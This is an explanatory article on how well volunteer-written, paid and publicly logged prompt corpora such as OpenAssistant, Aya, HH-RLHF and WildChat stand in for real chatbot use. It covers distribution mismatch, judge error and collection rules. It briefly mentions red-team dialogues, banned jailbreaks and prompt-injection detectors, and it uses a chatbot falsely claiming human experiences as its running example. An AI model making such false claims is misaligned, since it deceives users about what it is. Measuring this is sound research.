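# Human-written benign prompts as reference distributions for evaluating chatbots

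## What it means to use written prompts as a stand-in for ordinary users

A reference corpus is a fixed set of prompts or dialogues on which researchers measure how a chatbot behaves. Many such corpora contain messages that volunteers, employees or paid workers wrote at a project's request. Researchers outside the AI companies rarely get to see real users' conversations, so they use these messages instead and treat the results as evidence about ordinary, harmless use. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the prompts were produced, what behaviour the researchers are studying and how they will use the results.

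A university researcher might want to know how often a popular chatbot claims experiences it cannot have had, for instance by recommending a restaurant because it "ate there last week". She has no access to the company's traffic, so she takes 10,000 prompts from OpenAssistant Conversations, a corpus of prompts and dialogues that volunteers wrote under shared guidelines, and sends them to the model through its API (its interface for other software). The corpus is large enough for this. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) counts 55,507 user messages in it, of which 22,079 English prompts remain after deduplication and length filtering. Reading 10,000 responses by hand would take weeks, so she uses a judge model, a language model that labels responses for a behaviour according to written instructions. It flags 30 responses, or 0.3%. She would like to report this as the rate in ordinary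 use, but she has only measured how often one judge flagged responses to one set of written prompts.

A prompt is the text a model is given to answer. A turn is a single message from either the user or the model. In a multi-turn dialogue the two alternate, and later messages depend on earlier ones. The researcher's 10,000 prompts are elicited, meaning that people wrote them because a project, employer or study asked for them. An organic query is a message that someone sent to a chatbot for a purpose of their own. A single message, such as a request for a poem about autumn, could be either, but large collections of the two kinds can differ greatly.

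*Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) describes an older case from image recognition that shows how much elicited prompts can differ from those of real users. VQA, a collection of more than 750,000 questions about pictures, was built partly with blind users in mind, but its questions came from sighted crowd workers who were told to stump a smart robot. A later project, VizWiz, gathered questions from blind people about photographs they had taken themselves. Those questions were conversational and sometimes incomplete, 21% of them required reading text in the picture, and many couldn't be answered because the photograph was too poor. Models that could handle VQA struggled with VizWiz. The instruction to stump a robot makes VQA an extreme case, and a project that asks for everyday requests may come much closer to ordinary use.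 But most people who write prompts for such projects, like VQA's crowd workers, don't need the answers.

The companies have billions of queries from real users that could be used instead of written prompts, but such logs seldom become public. De Vries and colleagues attributed this to customer privacy and the commercial value of the data. Privacy matters more now that people discuss their health, work and families with chatbots. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a post from OpenAI, write that laboratories usually cannot share real conversations with academics or safety organisations. The best-known public log is WildChat, whose users agreed to the release of their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) calls it one of very few public datasets of its kind.

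### The rate she wants and the rate she gets

A model samples its responses, so the same prompt can produce the unwanted behaviour on one attempt and not on the next. If x is a prompt together with its context, p(x) is the chance that a response to x shows the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They found that this probability is small but above zero for many queries, including some that the model refuses on most attempts.

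Let P be the deployment distribution: the prompts, with their contexts, that a deployed assistant actually receives. Let Q be the distribution that the reference corpus samples. The two rates are then

r(P) = Σ P(x) · p(x)

r(Q) = Σ Q(x) · p(x)

where each sum runs over all possible prompts. In words, r(P) is the average of p(x) over deployment, with each prompt counted as often as users send it. It is the prevalence of the behaviour in ordinary use, and it is what the researcher wants. Her 30 flags in 10,000 estimate r(Q), with a 95% margin of about a tenth of a percentage point either way if the judge makes no mistakes. Another 90,000 prompts from the same source would shrink that margin. They would bring r(Q) no closer to r(P).

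P is also meaningful only for a specified product and period. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured rates in ChatGPT traffic using only conversations from users who allow their data to improve models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees, enterprise customers, the API, the coding product Codex and every conversation with an attached file. They acknowledge that their figures describe only this subset of traffic. People outside the company who write "in ordinary use" usually specify much less about the use they mean.

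Assuming that test prompts and deployment queries come from the same distribution can be a legitimate simplification. Jones and colleagues openly make this assumption because they study a different problem, failures so rare that they appear only in a deployment far larger than the test. In their misuse experiments, the assumption also held by design, because they generated all the queries by one procedure and then split them into a test set and a mock deployment. A researcher using a volunteer-written corpus has much less justification for the same assumption.

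### What has to hold for one rate to stand for the other

Four things have to be alike: the mix of prompts, their contexts, the settings of the model, and the accuracy of the judge.

The mix of prompts matters whenever p(x) varies from one kind of prompt to another. In an invented example, the chatbot claims a human experience in 0.1% of its responses to factual questions and in 2% of its responses to requests for personal advice. A corpus with 90% factual questions and 10% requests for advice gives r(Q) = 0.29%. If real users send 60% and 40%, then r(P) = 0.86%. The researcher's estimate would be too low by a factor of about three, even if there were nothing wrong with the model, the judge or the individual prompts. The mix would make no difference for a behaviour that is equally likely on every prompt, but few behaviours of interest are like that.

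Context is everything the model receives along with the latest message. De Vries and colleagues cite a simulated sales dialogue from 1983 in which a customer asks for the largest disk under one price, then asks for the largest under a higher price without mentioning disks. The second question makes no sense without the first. They also cite a small corpus of conversations with a database in which 36% of the questions depended on context. A deployed assistant therefore responds to a prefix, meaning the conversation up to and including the latest user message, which often contains files or web search results. A corpus of opening messages has no examples of such context, however well its topics match those of ordinary users.

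The settings matter because p(x) is specific to a particular system. The researcher used the API, while ordinary users type into a website or an app, where the company adds its own instructions and tools. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through the API and the chat interface to seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy over nine benchmarks was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Adding publicly circulating versions of the companies' hidden instructions, or varying the sampling and reasoning settings, did not reliably remove the difference. The companies do not reveal exactly which version of a model answers in the chat window, so part of the gap may come from a version mismatch that outsiders cannot check.

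Then there is the judge. If the true rate is r, and the judge wrongly flags a share α of clean responses and misses a share β of real cases, the measured rate is

(1 − β) · r + α · (1 − r)

When a behaviour is rare, false flags can far outnumber true ones. A judge that wrongly flagged three in every thousand clean responses would produce about 30 flags in the researcher's run even if the behaviour never occurred. If the same judge wrongly flagged ten in a thousand on real chats, which tend to be messier, the behaviour would appear more than three times as common in deployment as on the corpus, although the model never showed it.

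An overall accuracy figure for the judge does not rule this out. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026), the source of the formula, examined an automatic scorer that labelled whether models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. Over 288 responses, its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false flags, with 1 as perfect) was 0.916, which most researchers would accept. But it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of clean responses, depending on which of six ways of prompting was used. There were only 48 responses per condition, the reference labels came from another language model, and a statistical test could not rule out equal true error rates. A separate check on 300 matched cases is stronger evidence. The difference between two of the prompts was 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer's labels, but 2.3 according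 to the reference labels. Crayton compared prompts within one study, but the same arithmetic applies when comparing a corpus with a deployment.

### How much likeness each use needs

Researchers put reference corpora to at least three uses, and the four conditions do not bear on them equally.

One use of benign prompts is to measure a safety classifier's false alarm rate, the share of prompts it flags even though someone has judged them to carry no harmful request or intent. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) does this for a set of guardrail models on five "nominally benign" datasets: Dolly, whose prompts Databricks employees wrote, and four collections of mathematics problems, programming exercises and science questions. SingProbe itself flagged 0.04% of one model's responses and 0.01% of another's. The report cautions that nobody had fully audited the datasets for safety, so a few of the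 flags may be correct and the true false alarm rate slightly lower. A larger worry is that the measured rate may be too low for ordinary use, because schoolbook mathematics presumably gives a classifier few chances to raise a false alarm.

For this use, covering the relevant kinds of text matters more than matching their exact proportions. A classifier that flags half of a harmless corpus has a problem under almost any mix, but one that flags nothing may still flag harmless text of kinds the corpus lacks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) gives an example with detectors for prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in text that an AI agent reads. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs from agents' tools in one benchmark and 66.9% in another. A false-positive rate estimated from web pages would have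 been too low for these tool outputs by a factor of 60 or more.

Prevalence estimates have the strictest requirements, because an error in any of the four conditions directly affects the number being reported. Using organic queries is not enough to meet these requirements. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) samples 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, which has over a million transcripts, after removing those that met an immediate refusal and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. These exclusions are sensible for a study of how conversations go wrong unnoticed, but any percentage from the sample applies only to the English conversations that remained.

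At first sight, ranking models demands less of a corpus than estimating prevalence does, because a corpus that halves every model's rate leaves their order unchanged. Research on search engines has long relied on this, and *Tip of the Tongue Query Elicitation for Simulated Evaluation* (2025) validates elicited queries by checking whether they rank retrieval systems in the same order as questions people posted on a public forum. Similarly, the false alarm rates of the detectors just mentioned on one agent benchmark predicted their order on the other fairly well. A corpus can therefore be poor for estimating prevalence and still useful for ranking, which is why Sheahan and Carroll scored WildChat on the two separately when they compared it with OpenAI's production data.

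The order breaks down when models differ in which prompts they handle badly. A subtler problem is that users react to the model they are given. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which 100 users per model begin by asking for a routine email. Those who get an excellent draft return with a harder request, those who get a passable one ask for another routine email, and the rest leave. Both models write usable drafts for 90% of routine requests, but on hard requests the stronger model succeeds 70% of the time and the weaker 30%. The stronger model also writes more excellent drafts, so it receives 80 hard requests in the second round, while the weaker receives 10. Over both rounds, the stronger model's success rate is about 81%, against 87% for the weaker model, even though the stronger model would do at least as well on any fixed set of prompts.

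The numbers are invented, and how often real products reverse a ranking this way is an open question. Li shows that the two rankings must agree when the gap between models on common prompts is large enough relative to how much users' requests shift and how unevenly the new model performs. Still, the example shows that the definition of r(P) is incomplete. P depends partly on which model the company deploys, so comparing two models on "the" deployment distribution requires choosing which distribution to use.

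### Whether the test measures what its name claims

A test has what psychologists call construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, so that a high score on an intelligence test is evidence of intelligence. Here the construct is behaviour in ordinary use, and the test is running the chatbot on a set of written prompts.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that benchmark makers frequently took tasks from existing sources without making them representative of what they meant to measure. Of the benchmarks, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 12.3% relied only on convenience sampling, using whatever datasets were at hand. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate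 because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it mostly covers tests of ability, such as reasoning or programming, with much less on how often a behaviour occurs in everyday chats.

Borrowed test items reflect the purpose they were written for. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the borrowed questions does not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Similarly, volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant dialogues to train an assistant, and the dialogues were not drawn as a sample of what users ask.

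## How volunteers wrote and reviewed the OpenAssistant prompts and dialogues

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, and it needed example conversations for training. According to *Introduction to Open Assistant for developers*, a guide from LAION, the non-profit organisation that hosts the project's documentation, some people played the user, others played the assistant, and a language model then learned to imitate the assistant's side. Volunteers also ranked competing replies to the same message, and these rankings were used to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers and steers further training. Once the training data contains many requests to shorten an email, another adds little, but an unusual or difficult question may add a lot. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) therefore wanted prompt writers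 to explore "a diverse and challenging set of inputs".

### From one prompt to a tree of replies

Contributors could pick a task on the project's website or let the site pick one for them. Those writing an opening prompt saw a short instruction from LAION's *Providing an initial prompt or user reply*, which told them "you will play the role of a person interacting with the chatbot" and asked for a variety of assignments that might come up in daily use. The task was to imagine a user, though volunteers could also submit questions they really wanted answered, and some surely did.

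A sample conversation in the dataset card for OpenAssistant's first release opens by asking why we can't divide by zero. Under the settings in the appendices to *OpenAssistant Conversations*, three volunteers review such a prompt. They mark whether it is spam, is in the right language, lacks a clear request, or contains personal data, hate speech or sexual content. They also rate qualities such as creativity and politeness on five-point scales. The acceptance threshold is 0.6. The paper does not define the scale, but if 0.6 is the share of reviewers who must accept the prompt, two out of three are enough. A prompt with more than four red flags is rejected regardless, and moderators can delete any message by hand.

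LAION's *Guidelines* define an opening prompt as spam if it is an unlikely way to start a conversation with the assistant, and base its quality on how well it follows the guidelines. Reviewers working in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old, therefore checked each prompt against their own idea of plausible chatbot use, and no step in the process compared the prompts with a log of real use.

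Once the project selects an accepted prompt for continuation, other volunteers write assistant replies to it, often after looking things up. A volunteer who can see the conversation so far then writes the next message and has to continue as the same user, although a different volunteer probably wrote the opening. Three people review each of these messages too. They always fill in the complete set of labels for opening prompts and assistant replies, but only one time in ten for user follow-ups, so the corpus has much less data on the quality of later user turns.

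When a message has two or more replies, at least three volunteers rank them, and the project merges their rankings using the ranked pairs voting method. For each pair of replies, the project counts how many volunteers prefer each one. It then accepts the results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. If two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the merged order is A, B, C. A researcher who wants a single conversation from each opening prompt can follow the best-ranked reply at every step.

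All the messages that descend from one opening prompt form a conversation tree. Any path from the opening prompt down to a later message is one possible conversation. The published settings allow a depth of at most 5 and at most two replies per message, ask for one user follow-up per assistant reply, and aim for nine messages in total. A tree that fills up level by level reaches that target exactly, as 1 + 2 + 2 + 4:

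```
opening prompt
├── assistant reply
│   └── user follow-up
│       ├── assistant reply
│       └── assistant reply
└── assistant reply
    └── user follow-up
        ├── assistant reply
        └── assistant reply
```

This tree has three user messages, so a researcher could take three prefixes from it for a tested model to answer. One is the opening prompt alone. The other two start with that prompt and differ only in what follows, so they are not independent examples of what people ask. They also contain assistant turns that a human wrote, which complicates using them to test another model.

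The OpenAssistant site keeps requesting user follow-ups from volunteers until a conversation tree is large enough, even if a real user would already have stopped because she had her answer or had given up. The length of these conversations and the proportion that go beyond one turn therefore result from the site's settings. The instructions also partly shape what the follow-ups contain. Köpf and colleagues suggested that a user reply might ask for clarification, modify the original intent or change direction altogether. In the example on the dataset card, the user follows up by complaining that maths is confusing and moves on to irrational numbers.

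### The prompt lottery

Writing opening prompts was popular, but answering them was hard work. To balance the two tasks, Köpf and colleagues used a lottery to choose which prompts would grow into full trees. The published settings allowed at most 100 active trees at once. Of the 66,497 trees in the first release, 52,159 (78%) are single prompts still waiting in the lottery, and only 10,968 are complete. The complete trees average 8.4 messages, close to the target of nine.

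The corpus therefore has many more opening prompts than user follow-ups. Of its 91,829 user messages, at most 25,332 can be follow-ups, because every tree starts with a user message. The total also depends on which file a researcher downloads and how she filters it, which is presumably why the survey of prompt datasets cited earlier counted 55,507 user messages. It is not entirely clear whether the waiting prompts have passed review. Köpf and colleagues describe the lottery as coming before the review, but OpenAssistant also offers a separate file of prompts with a positive review, including some still in the lottery. That file is the better starting point for anyone who needs reviewed prompts.

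With a random draw, the prompts that open the growing trees would be a fair sample of the pool, but later steps are more selective. The site automatically halts a tree if more than 25 volunteers skip replying to one of its messages. People probably skip prompts that are long, dull or too specialised for them, so the complete trees may have fewer such prompts than the pool has.

Under the published settings, the site also stops asking for new prompts in a language once 1,000 prompts in that language are waiting. With 35 languages, that would allow about 35,000 waiting prompts, but the release contains 52,159. The published values therefore cannot have applied throughout collection, and Köpf and colleagues mention that they varied the settings during that time. The number of prompts in a language depends on this queue as well as on how many people had something to ask.

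### Who wrote the messages

The first release contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks. Language models generated 8,576 of the messages, about 5%, and a field in the data marks these so researchers can exclude them.

English accounts for 45% of the messages and Spanish for 27%, followed by Russian with 6% and German and Chinese with 3% each. Köpf and colleagues attribute the English share to the project's origins in the English-speaking open-source community, and the Spanish share to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. Basque has 947 messages, while Bengali has 82 and Indonesian 115, although both have vastly more speakers. A rate averaged over the whole corpus would reflect this accidental mix of languages, and even researchers who keep only the English messages cannot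 tell from the language label where the writers live.

The project announced a survey of its contributors on its Discord chat server and received 270 responses, from at most 2% of the volunteers. The full version of the paper reports that 89.1% of respondents identified as male and that their median age was 26. They varied widely in education, familiarity with AI and motives for taking part. For 111 of them, OpenAssistant was the first community project they had contributed to. About 41% agreed that the tasks were repetitive, but over 95% were glad to have contributed.

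Köpf and colleagues point out that a survey announced on Discord favours people who were active there at the time. This bias may matter less for judging the prompts, because a small number of very active volunteers wrote a large share of the corpus. The survey could therefore describe whoever wrote a typical message better than it describes the typical volunteer. Either way, the people imagining what ordinary users would ask were mostly young men who had sought out an open-source AI project.

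Köpf and colleagues warn that the corpus probably over-represents the interests of its most engaged contributors. The English messages cover a wide range of topics, from cooking and music to biology and quantum physics, but a list of topics does not show how often real users raise each one. The paper suggests that future projects could give each writer a random Wikipedia page as a topic. That would make the corpus less dependent on a few people's interests, but it would not bring the topics any closer to what people ask a chatbot.

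### What the writing rules do to the distribution

Let w(x) be how often volunteers think of a prompt x when they set out to play a user, and let a(x) be the chance that x gets past the rules, either because the writer sees no objection to it or because the reviewers let it through. The distribution of accepted prompts is then

Q(x) = w(x) · a(x) / Σ w(y) · a(y)

where the sum runs over all prompts y that volunteers might think of. Some rules change w, so that a kind of prompt becomes more or less common. Others push a(x) to zero for a whole kind of prompt. A researcher can try to correct the first sort of change by counting some prompts more than others, but no weighting brings back prompts that are absent.

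LAION asked writers for questions "that reflect real-life situations and needs", which brings the prompts closer to ordinary use, as far as volunteers can guess what that is. The same list also asks for questions one might put to a search engine or a specialist, and for requests that need lateral thinking or specialised knowledge. These instructions favour self-contained questions of some difficulty. Volunteers who have no essay to finish or script to fix also have less text to paste in, so requests to work on the user's own text are probably rarer than in deployment.

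Writers also had to vary their phrasing, their politeness and the amount of context they gave. The corpus therefore contains a range of styles, but their shares reflect this instruction rather than the habits of real users. If most users type terse commands, a representative sample would consist mostly of terse commands, whereas a volunteer following the instruction will also write chatty prompts and prompts with three sentences of background. This could affect a researcher's count of claims of human experience, because a chatbot may well be more likely to make such claims in a chatty exchange than in reply to a bare query.

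Other rules required writers to avoid typos and grammatical errors and to make a clear request in every prompt. Taken literally, this excludes a misspelled question, a bare greeting, a paragraph pasted in without instructions and half a sentence sent by accident. Two further rules exclude unannounced changes of topic and, in most cases, replies in another language. The project's organisers knew that real users would be less orderly. In LAION's *Examples*, written partly for volunteers playing the assistant, one user says hello, types a string of random characters and then swears at the chatbot. Volunteers playing the assistant had to know how to answer such messages, even though the rules told those playing the user not to write them. Some untidy prompts doubtless got through, but the corpus offers few chances to detect a classifier or model that handles garbled text badly.

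The guidelines also prohibited jailbreaks, meaning attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, and any request that the assistant could only refuse. For measuring false alarms this is an advantage, since a researcher wants harmful requests out of the way. For prevalence it leaves a gap whose size the corpus can't reveal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot shows some unwanted behaviour in 0.3% of its responses to permitted prompts and in 20% of its responses to prohibited ones, which make up 1% of deployment. The true rate is then

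0.99 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.5%

The corpus would give 0.3% regardless of how many prompts the researcher used. Sensitive subjects remain, though. LAION's worked examples include a question about fractal wood burning (a craft that can electrocute people), one about which European countries offer assisted suicide, and one from a man with a broken leg who wants to make his own cast. The assistant was supposed to answer with warnings where it could.

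### How a rule against repetition hides what is common

Another rule barred volunteers from submitting a prompt "similar or identical to a prompt you previously submitted". This makes sense for training data, because duplicates waste effort, but it makes the prompts less useful for measuring how common a request is, because each person's repeated requests are left out. Someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite an email every working day makes about 20 such requests a month, but under the rule she could submit only one.

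The size of the effect depends on how much each person writes. Suppose that a volunteer thinks of n prompts, each drawn independently from her own real use, and discards any that repeats an earlier one. A request that makes up a share f of her use then appears among her submissions with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

and it can appear only once. For a request with a share of 20% and another with a share of 2%, the results are as follows.

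| Prompts she thinks of (n) | Chance that the 20% request appears | Chance that the 2% request appears | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 10 |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 4.9 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 |

If each volunteer writes one prompt, the common request appears ten times as often as the rare one, as it should. If each writes 50, the ratio falls to 1.6, and it approaches 1 as they write more. At that point the corpus shows what people ask but not how often they ask it. Very active volunteers, whose prompts flatten these differences in frequency the most, wrote much of OpenAssistant.

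The prompts still carry some information about how common a request is, because the rule against repetition applied only to a volunteer's own earlier prompts. Two people could both ask for an email to be rewritten, and more common requests would tend to come from more people. Enforcement was probably loose too, because reviewers saw a message and the conversation before it, but not the writer's other submissions. The data include an identifier for each contributor, so a researcher could avoid the distortion by keeping only each person's first prompt, though this would leave a much smaller corpus. Many researchers instead unintentionally remove the repeats between volunteers, as the survey of prompt datasets did when it deduplicated the English prompts.

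### Text pasted from ChatGPT

The project collected its data just as ChatGPT was spreading, and volunteers who wanted points on the site's leaderboards could have ChatGPT write for them. The guidelines prohibited pasting in unedited ChatGPT text, and the project banned users it caught doing so and deleted their contributions. Automatic checks removed messages with phrases such as "as a large language model", and other volunteers could vote down generic-sounding text. Köpf and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that these measures cannot catch everything and that further filtering may be necessary. They also note in the main text that some users may have entered data by automated means.

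The screening seems to have been designed for assistant replies. LAION's guidelines ban pasting in the instructions for playing the assistant, but not in those for writing prompts. The telltale phrases are also ones that chatbots use to describe themselves in answers. If a volunteer asked ChatGPT for 20 questions that a user might ask and submitted them one by one, the questions would contain none of these phrases, and a reviewer would see 20 clear requests without typos. The number of prompts produced this way is unknown. They would be a particular problem in a reference corpus because they reflect how a language model imitates users' questions.

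### The later release

Collection continued for some months after the first release. On 24 October 2023 Yannic Kilcher, one of the project's founders, announced its end in a video. The software developer Simon Willison, in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, summarised the reasons. Other teams had used the data in training, and the OpenAssistant team could no longer justify the work of moderation and running the infrastructure. LAION describes the second release as the final one. OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* gives its contents, which compare with the first release as follows.

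| | First release (to 12 April 2023) | Second release (to 5 November 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 161,443 | 208,584 |
| Trees | 66,497 | 70,642 |
| Trees ready for export | 10,364 | 13,854 |
| Single prompts in the lottery | 52,159 | 44,550 |
| English | 45% | 41% |
| Spanish | 27% | 23% |
| Russian | 6% | 8% |
| Chinese | 3% | 5% |

Between the two releases, the corpus gained about 47,000 messages but only about 4,000 trees, so most of the later work went into continuing and answering existing prompts. The second release is therefore more useful to researchers who need dialogues than to those who need opening prompts. The mix of languages also changed noticeably in seven months, so "OpenAssistant" doesn't identify a single reference corpus without a release and a file name. Neither release has anything from after 2023, so both lack the kinds of requests that people have since learned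 to make of chatbots.

### Aya, a multilingual volunteer corpus

OpenAssistant's organisers let their mix of languages depend on publicity. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a volunteer project that aimed to cover as many languages as possible. The project had 2,997 registered users in 119 countries and produced 204,114 prompts with answers in 65 languages, only about 2% of them in English. Its information about contributors is better than OpenAssistant's because it comes from a registration form instead of an optional survey. About 68% of users identified as male and 28.5% as female, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35.

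Aya contributors wrote each prompt together with its answer instead of building conversation trees, and the project encouraged examples that represented their language, culture, literature, history and region. Because they also had to supply the answer, contributors had good reason to ask about things they already knew. The samples that Singh and colleagues print include questions about the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia, the author of the book *La Sagouine* and the number of nests in a pigeon tower in the Iranian town of Meybod, which read like quiz questions. People usually ask chatbots such things because they don't know the answer, and much of what people want from a chatbot has no answer that a contributor could write from memory.

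Of the entries, 138,844 are original and 65,270 are edited versions of existing ones, including 43,641 edits of Aya's own originals. An edit counted as a new entry if it changed at least five characters across the prompt and answer combined. The same question can appear twice in nearly the same words, so a researcher who wants distinct prompts is better off using only the originals.

The number of entries and contributors varies widely by language. Malagasy has the most entries, 14,597, and Kurdish the fewest, 79. The median language had 15 contributors, but in 12 languages five people or fewer wrote everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did. A rate measured on the Zulu prompts would therefore reflect one volunteer's ideas. Even in the larger languages, one person's misunderstanding can affect many entries. A contributor to English, Somali and Standard Arabic made 3,684 submissions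 in which the prompt was an extract from a text, with no request, and the answer was its continuation.

Aya also offers some direct evidence that a project's rules change what volunteers write. Halfway through, Singh and colleagues introduced the Aya Score, which rated contributors on quality as well as quantity, along with guidance that included turning short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. The answers became markedly longer. Reviewers also tended to approve longer entries more often, with a correlation of 0.27. The number of submissions rose at the same time, so a change in who was contributing may explain part of the increase in length. The measured change is also in the answers rather than the prompts, although contributors earned a point for editing either.

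## Other sources of ordinary prompts: paid writers, employees and chat logs

OpenAssistant and Aya relied on volunteers, who largely wrote about what interested them. A project that pays its writers has more control over who they are and what they write, while logs of real chats need no commissioned writers. Researchers who want ordinary prompts use both sources, and tend to trust the logs more because real users typed the prompts. But these logs include only chats that somebody decided to make public, which most users never do.

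### Anthropic's paid crowdworkers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues between paid workers and Anthropic's own language models. The dataset has two parts. For the helpfulness part, workers asked for help, advice or the completion of a task, and at each step continued with the more helpful and honest of two replies. For the red-team part, they tried to make the model say something harmful and continued with the more harmful reply. Only the helpfulness part could pass for ordinary use, so loading both parts together mixes benign prompts with attacks.

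The helpfulness part contains about 118,000 choices between two replies, and the red-team part about 44,000. A conversation typically includes four such choices, which suggests roughly 30,000 and 11,000 conversations.

Very few people wrote most of this data. The workers came from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and from the freelance site Upwork. At one point, about 20 MTurk workers had written about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues checked these workers' writing, kept those whose dialogues were the most sophisticated and varied, and built up a group of about 30 regulars from both sites. A larger pool of MTurk workers mostly received red-team tasks, so the two parts have different writers as well as different instructions. Of the 28 regulars who answered a survey, 13 were women, a much more even balance than OpenAssistant's. But all the MTurk workers lived in the United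 States, and a few dozen people can think of only a limited range of things to ask about.

Upwork freelancers earned an hourly rate, while MTurk workers earned a fee per task, which encouraged them to finish conversations quickly. Among the regular workers, those on MTurk usually produced 80–85% of a week's data, so the typical dialogue length partly reflects the payment method. Anthropic, like OpenAssistant, discouraged repetition, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this pushed experienced workers towards more esoteric conversations.

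Midway through the project, the regulars received a message suggesting things to try. Some suggestions bring the prompts closer to real use than OpenAssistant's rules do, such as pasting in a Wikipedia article and asking questions about it, or having a Reddit post rewritten in the style of a newspaper. Another was to ask the model "Do you have a family?" and encourage it to admit that it is an AI. This is a problem for the researcher in the opening example, who wants to know how often a chatbot claims human experiences. These prompts probably invite such claims far more often than ordinary users' prompts do, so she would have to find and remove them before reporting a rate.

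The conversation history is also unusual. Workers in the helpfulness part always continued with the better of two replies, so the earlier assistant turns there are better than the same model would have given an ordinary user, while those in the red-team part are worse. The models were early ones, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and workers chatted with them before ChatGPT shaped what the public expected from a chatbot.

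### Labellers, employees and recruited participants

OpenAI lacked suitable prompts when it developed InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT released in early 2022, because users of the earlier GPT-3 seldom typed plain instructions. It had a team of about 40 contractors, whom it called labellers, write some. For some prompts they could invent any task, as long as the tasks varied. For others they wrote an instruction with several worked examples. They also wrote prompts based on the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's API.

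Writing prompts to fit those applications is appealing because each imagined request is based on a real person's stated purpose. However, the applicants were mainly developers with a product in mind, and it is hard to predict from a stated purpose how someone will phrase a question. Labellers wrote about 11,000 of the roughly 13,000 training prompts for the first stage, as well as the example answers. OpenAI did not release these prompts, but other projects used its list of task types, which included brainstorming, summarising and rewriting, as a template.

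The software company Databricks collected the Dolly dataset from its own employees in March and April 2023, through a contest with prizes for the top 20 contributors. Employees chose among eight task types, seven of them taken from InstructGPT, and wrote both prompts and answers. They could copy reference passages from Wikipedia but no other website, and they could not use a chatbot. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) counts 15,011 entries, each with one prompt and one answer. The user's side averages 110 tokens (word fragments), against 33 in OpenAssistant, presumably because of the Wikipedia passages. Real users also paste in text, but it is more likely to be their own draft or an email they have to answer.

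The AI company Hugging Face released No Robots later in 2023, following the same list. Paid annotators wrote 10,000 prompts with answers, most of them single exchanges. In both datasets, the share of each task type depends on what the organisers asked for and what the writers chose to write. Researchers can therefore use them to test how a model handles a request for a summary, but not to estimate how often people make that request.

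PRISM (2024) recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. The participants are far more diverse than a company's staff, and the release links each conversation to the participant's survey answers. But PRISM was designed to study disagreement about how AI should behave, so it asked participants to devote some conversations to their values and others to controversial subjects. Only the conversations with no set theme could serve as a sample of ordinary use, and even in those, participants were there to evaluate chatbots.

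### How real chats become public

Public logs contain messages from real users rather than imagined ones, but they include only some chats. Let s(x) be the probability that a message x ends up in the public log. The earlier formula for OpenAssistant's accepted prompts then gives the log's distribution if we replace w(x) with P(x) and a(x) with s(x). The log matches deployment only if s(x) is about the same for every kind of prompt, which is unlikely because people choose which service to use for which purpose and which chats to show to strangers.

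WildChat's creators at the Allen Institute for AI hosted free chatbots on Hugging Face that ran on OpenAI's models. *AI FICTION IN THE WILD* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) reports that visitors needed no account but had to consent twice, the second time to a notice that their data "may be published or shared". The service also had looser usage limits than an ordinary ChatGPT account. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the service might attract people with technical knowledge who already knew Hugging Face, people who couldn't pay, people in countries without access to ChatGPT, and people who wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited material. Nobody knows the proportions, because the users are anonymous.

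Consent can also change what a person types. Someone who has just agreed to have her chats published may leave out her employer's name or ask about her marriage on another service. As with the prompts that OpenAssistant's rules excluded, weighting the data cannot replace what was left out.

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 from a demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the replies of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The project has since released further sets of Arena conversations with votes. Gupta and colleagues think that Chatbot Arena's game-like setting probably alters what people ask. A visitor who wants to see which model is cleverer has good reason to type a riddle whose answer she already knows.

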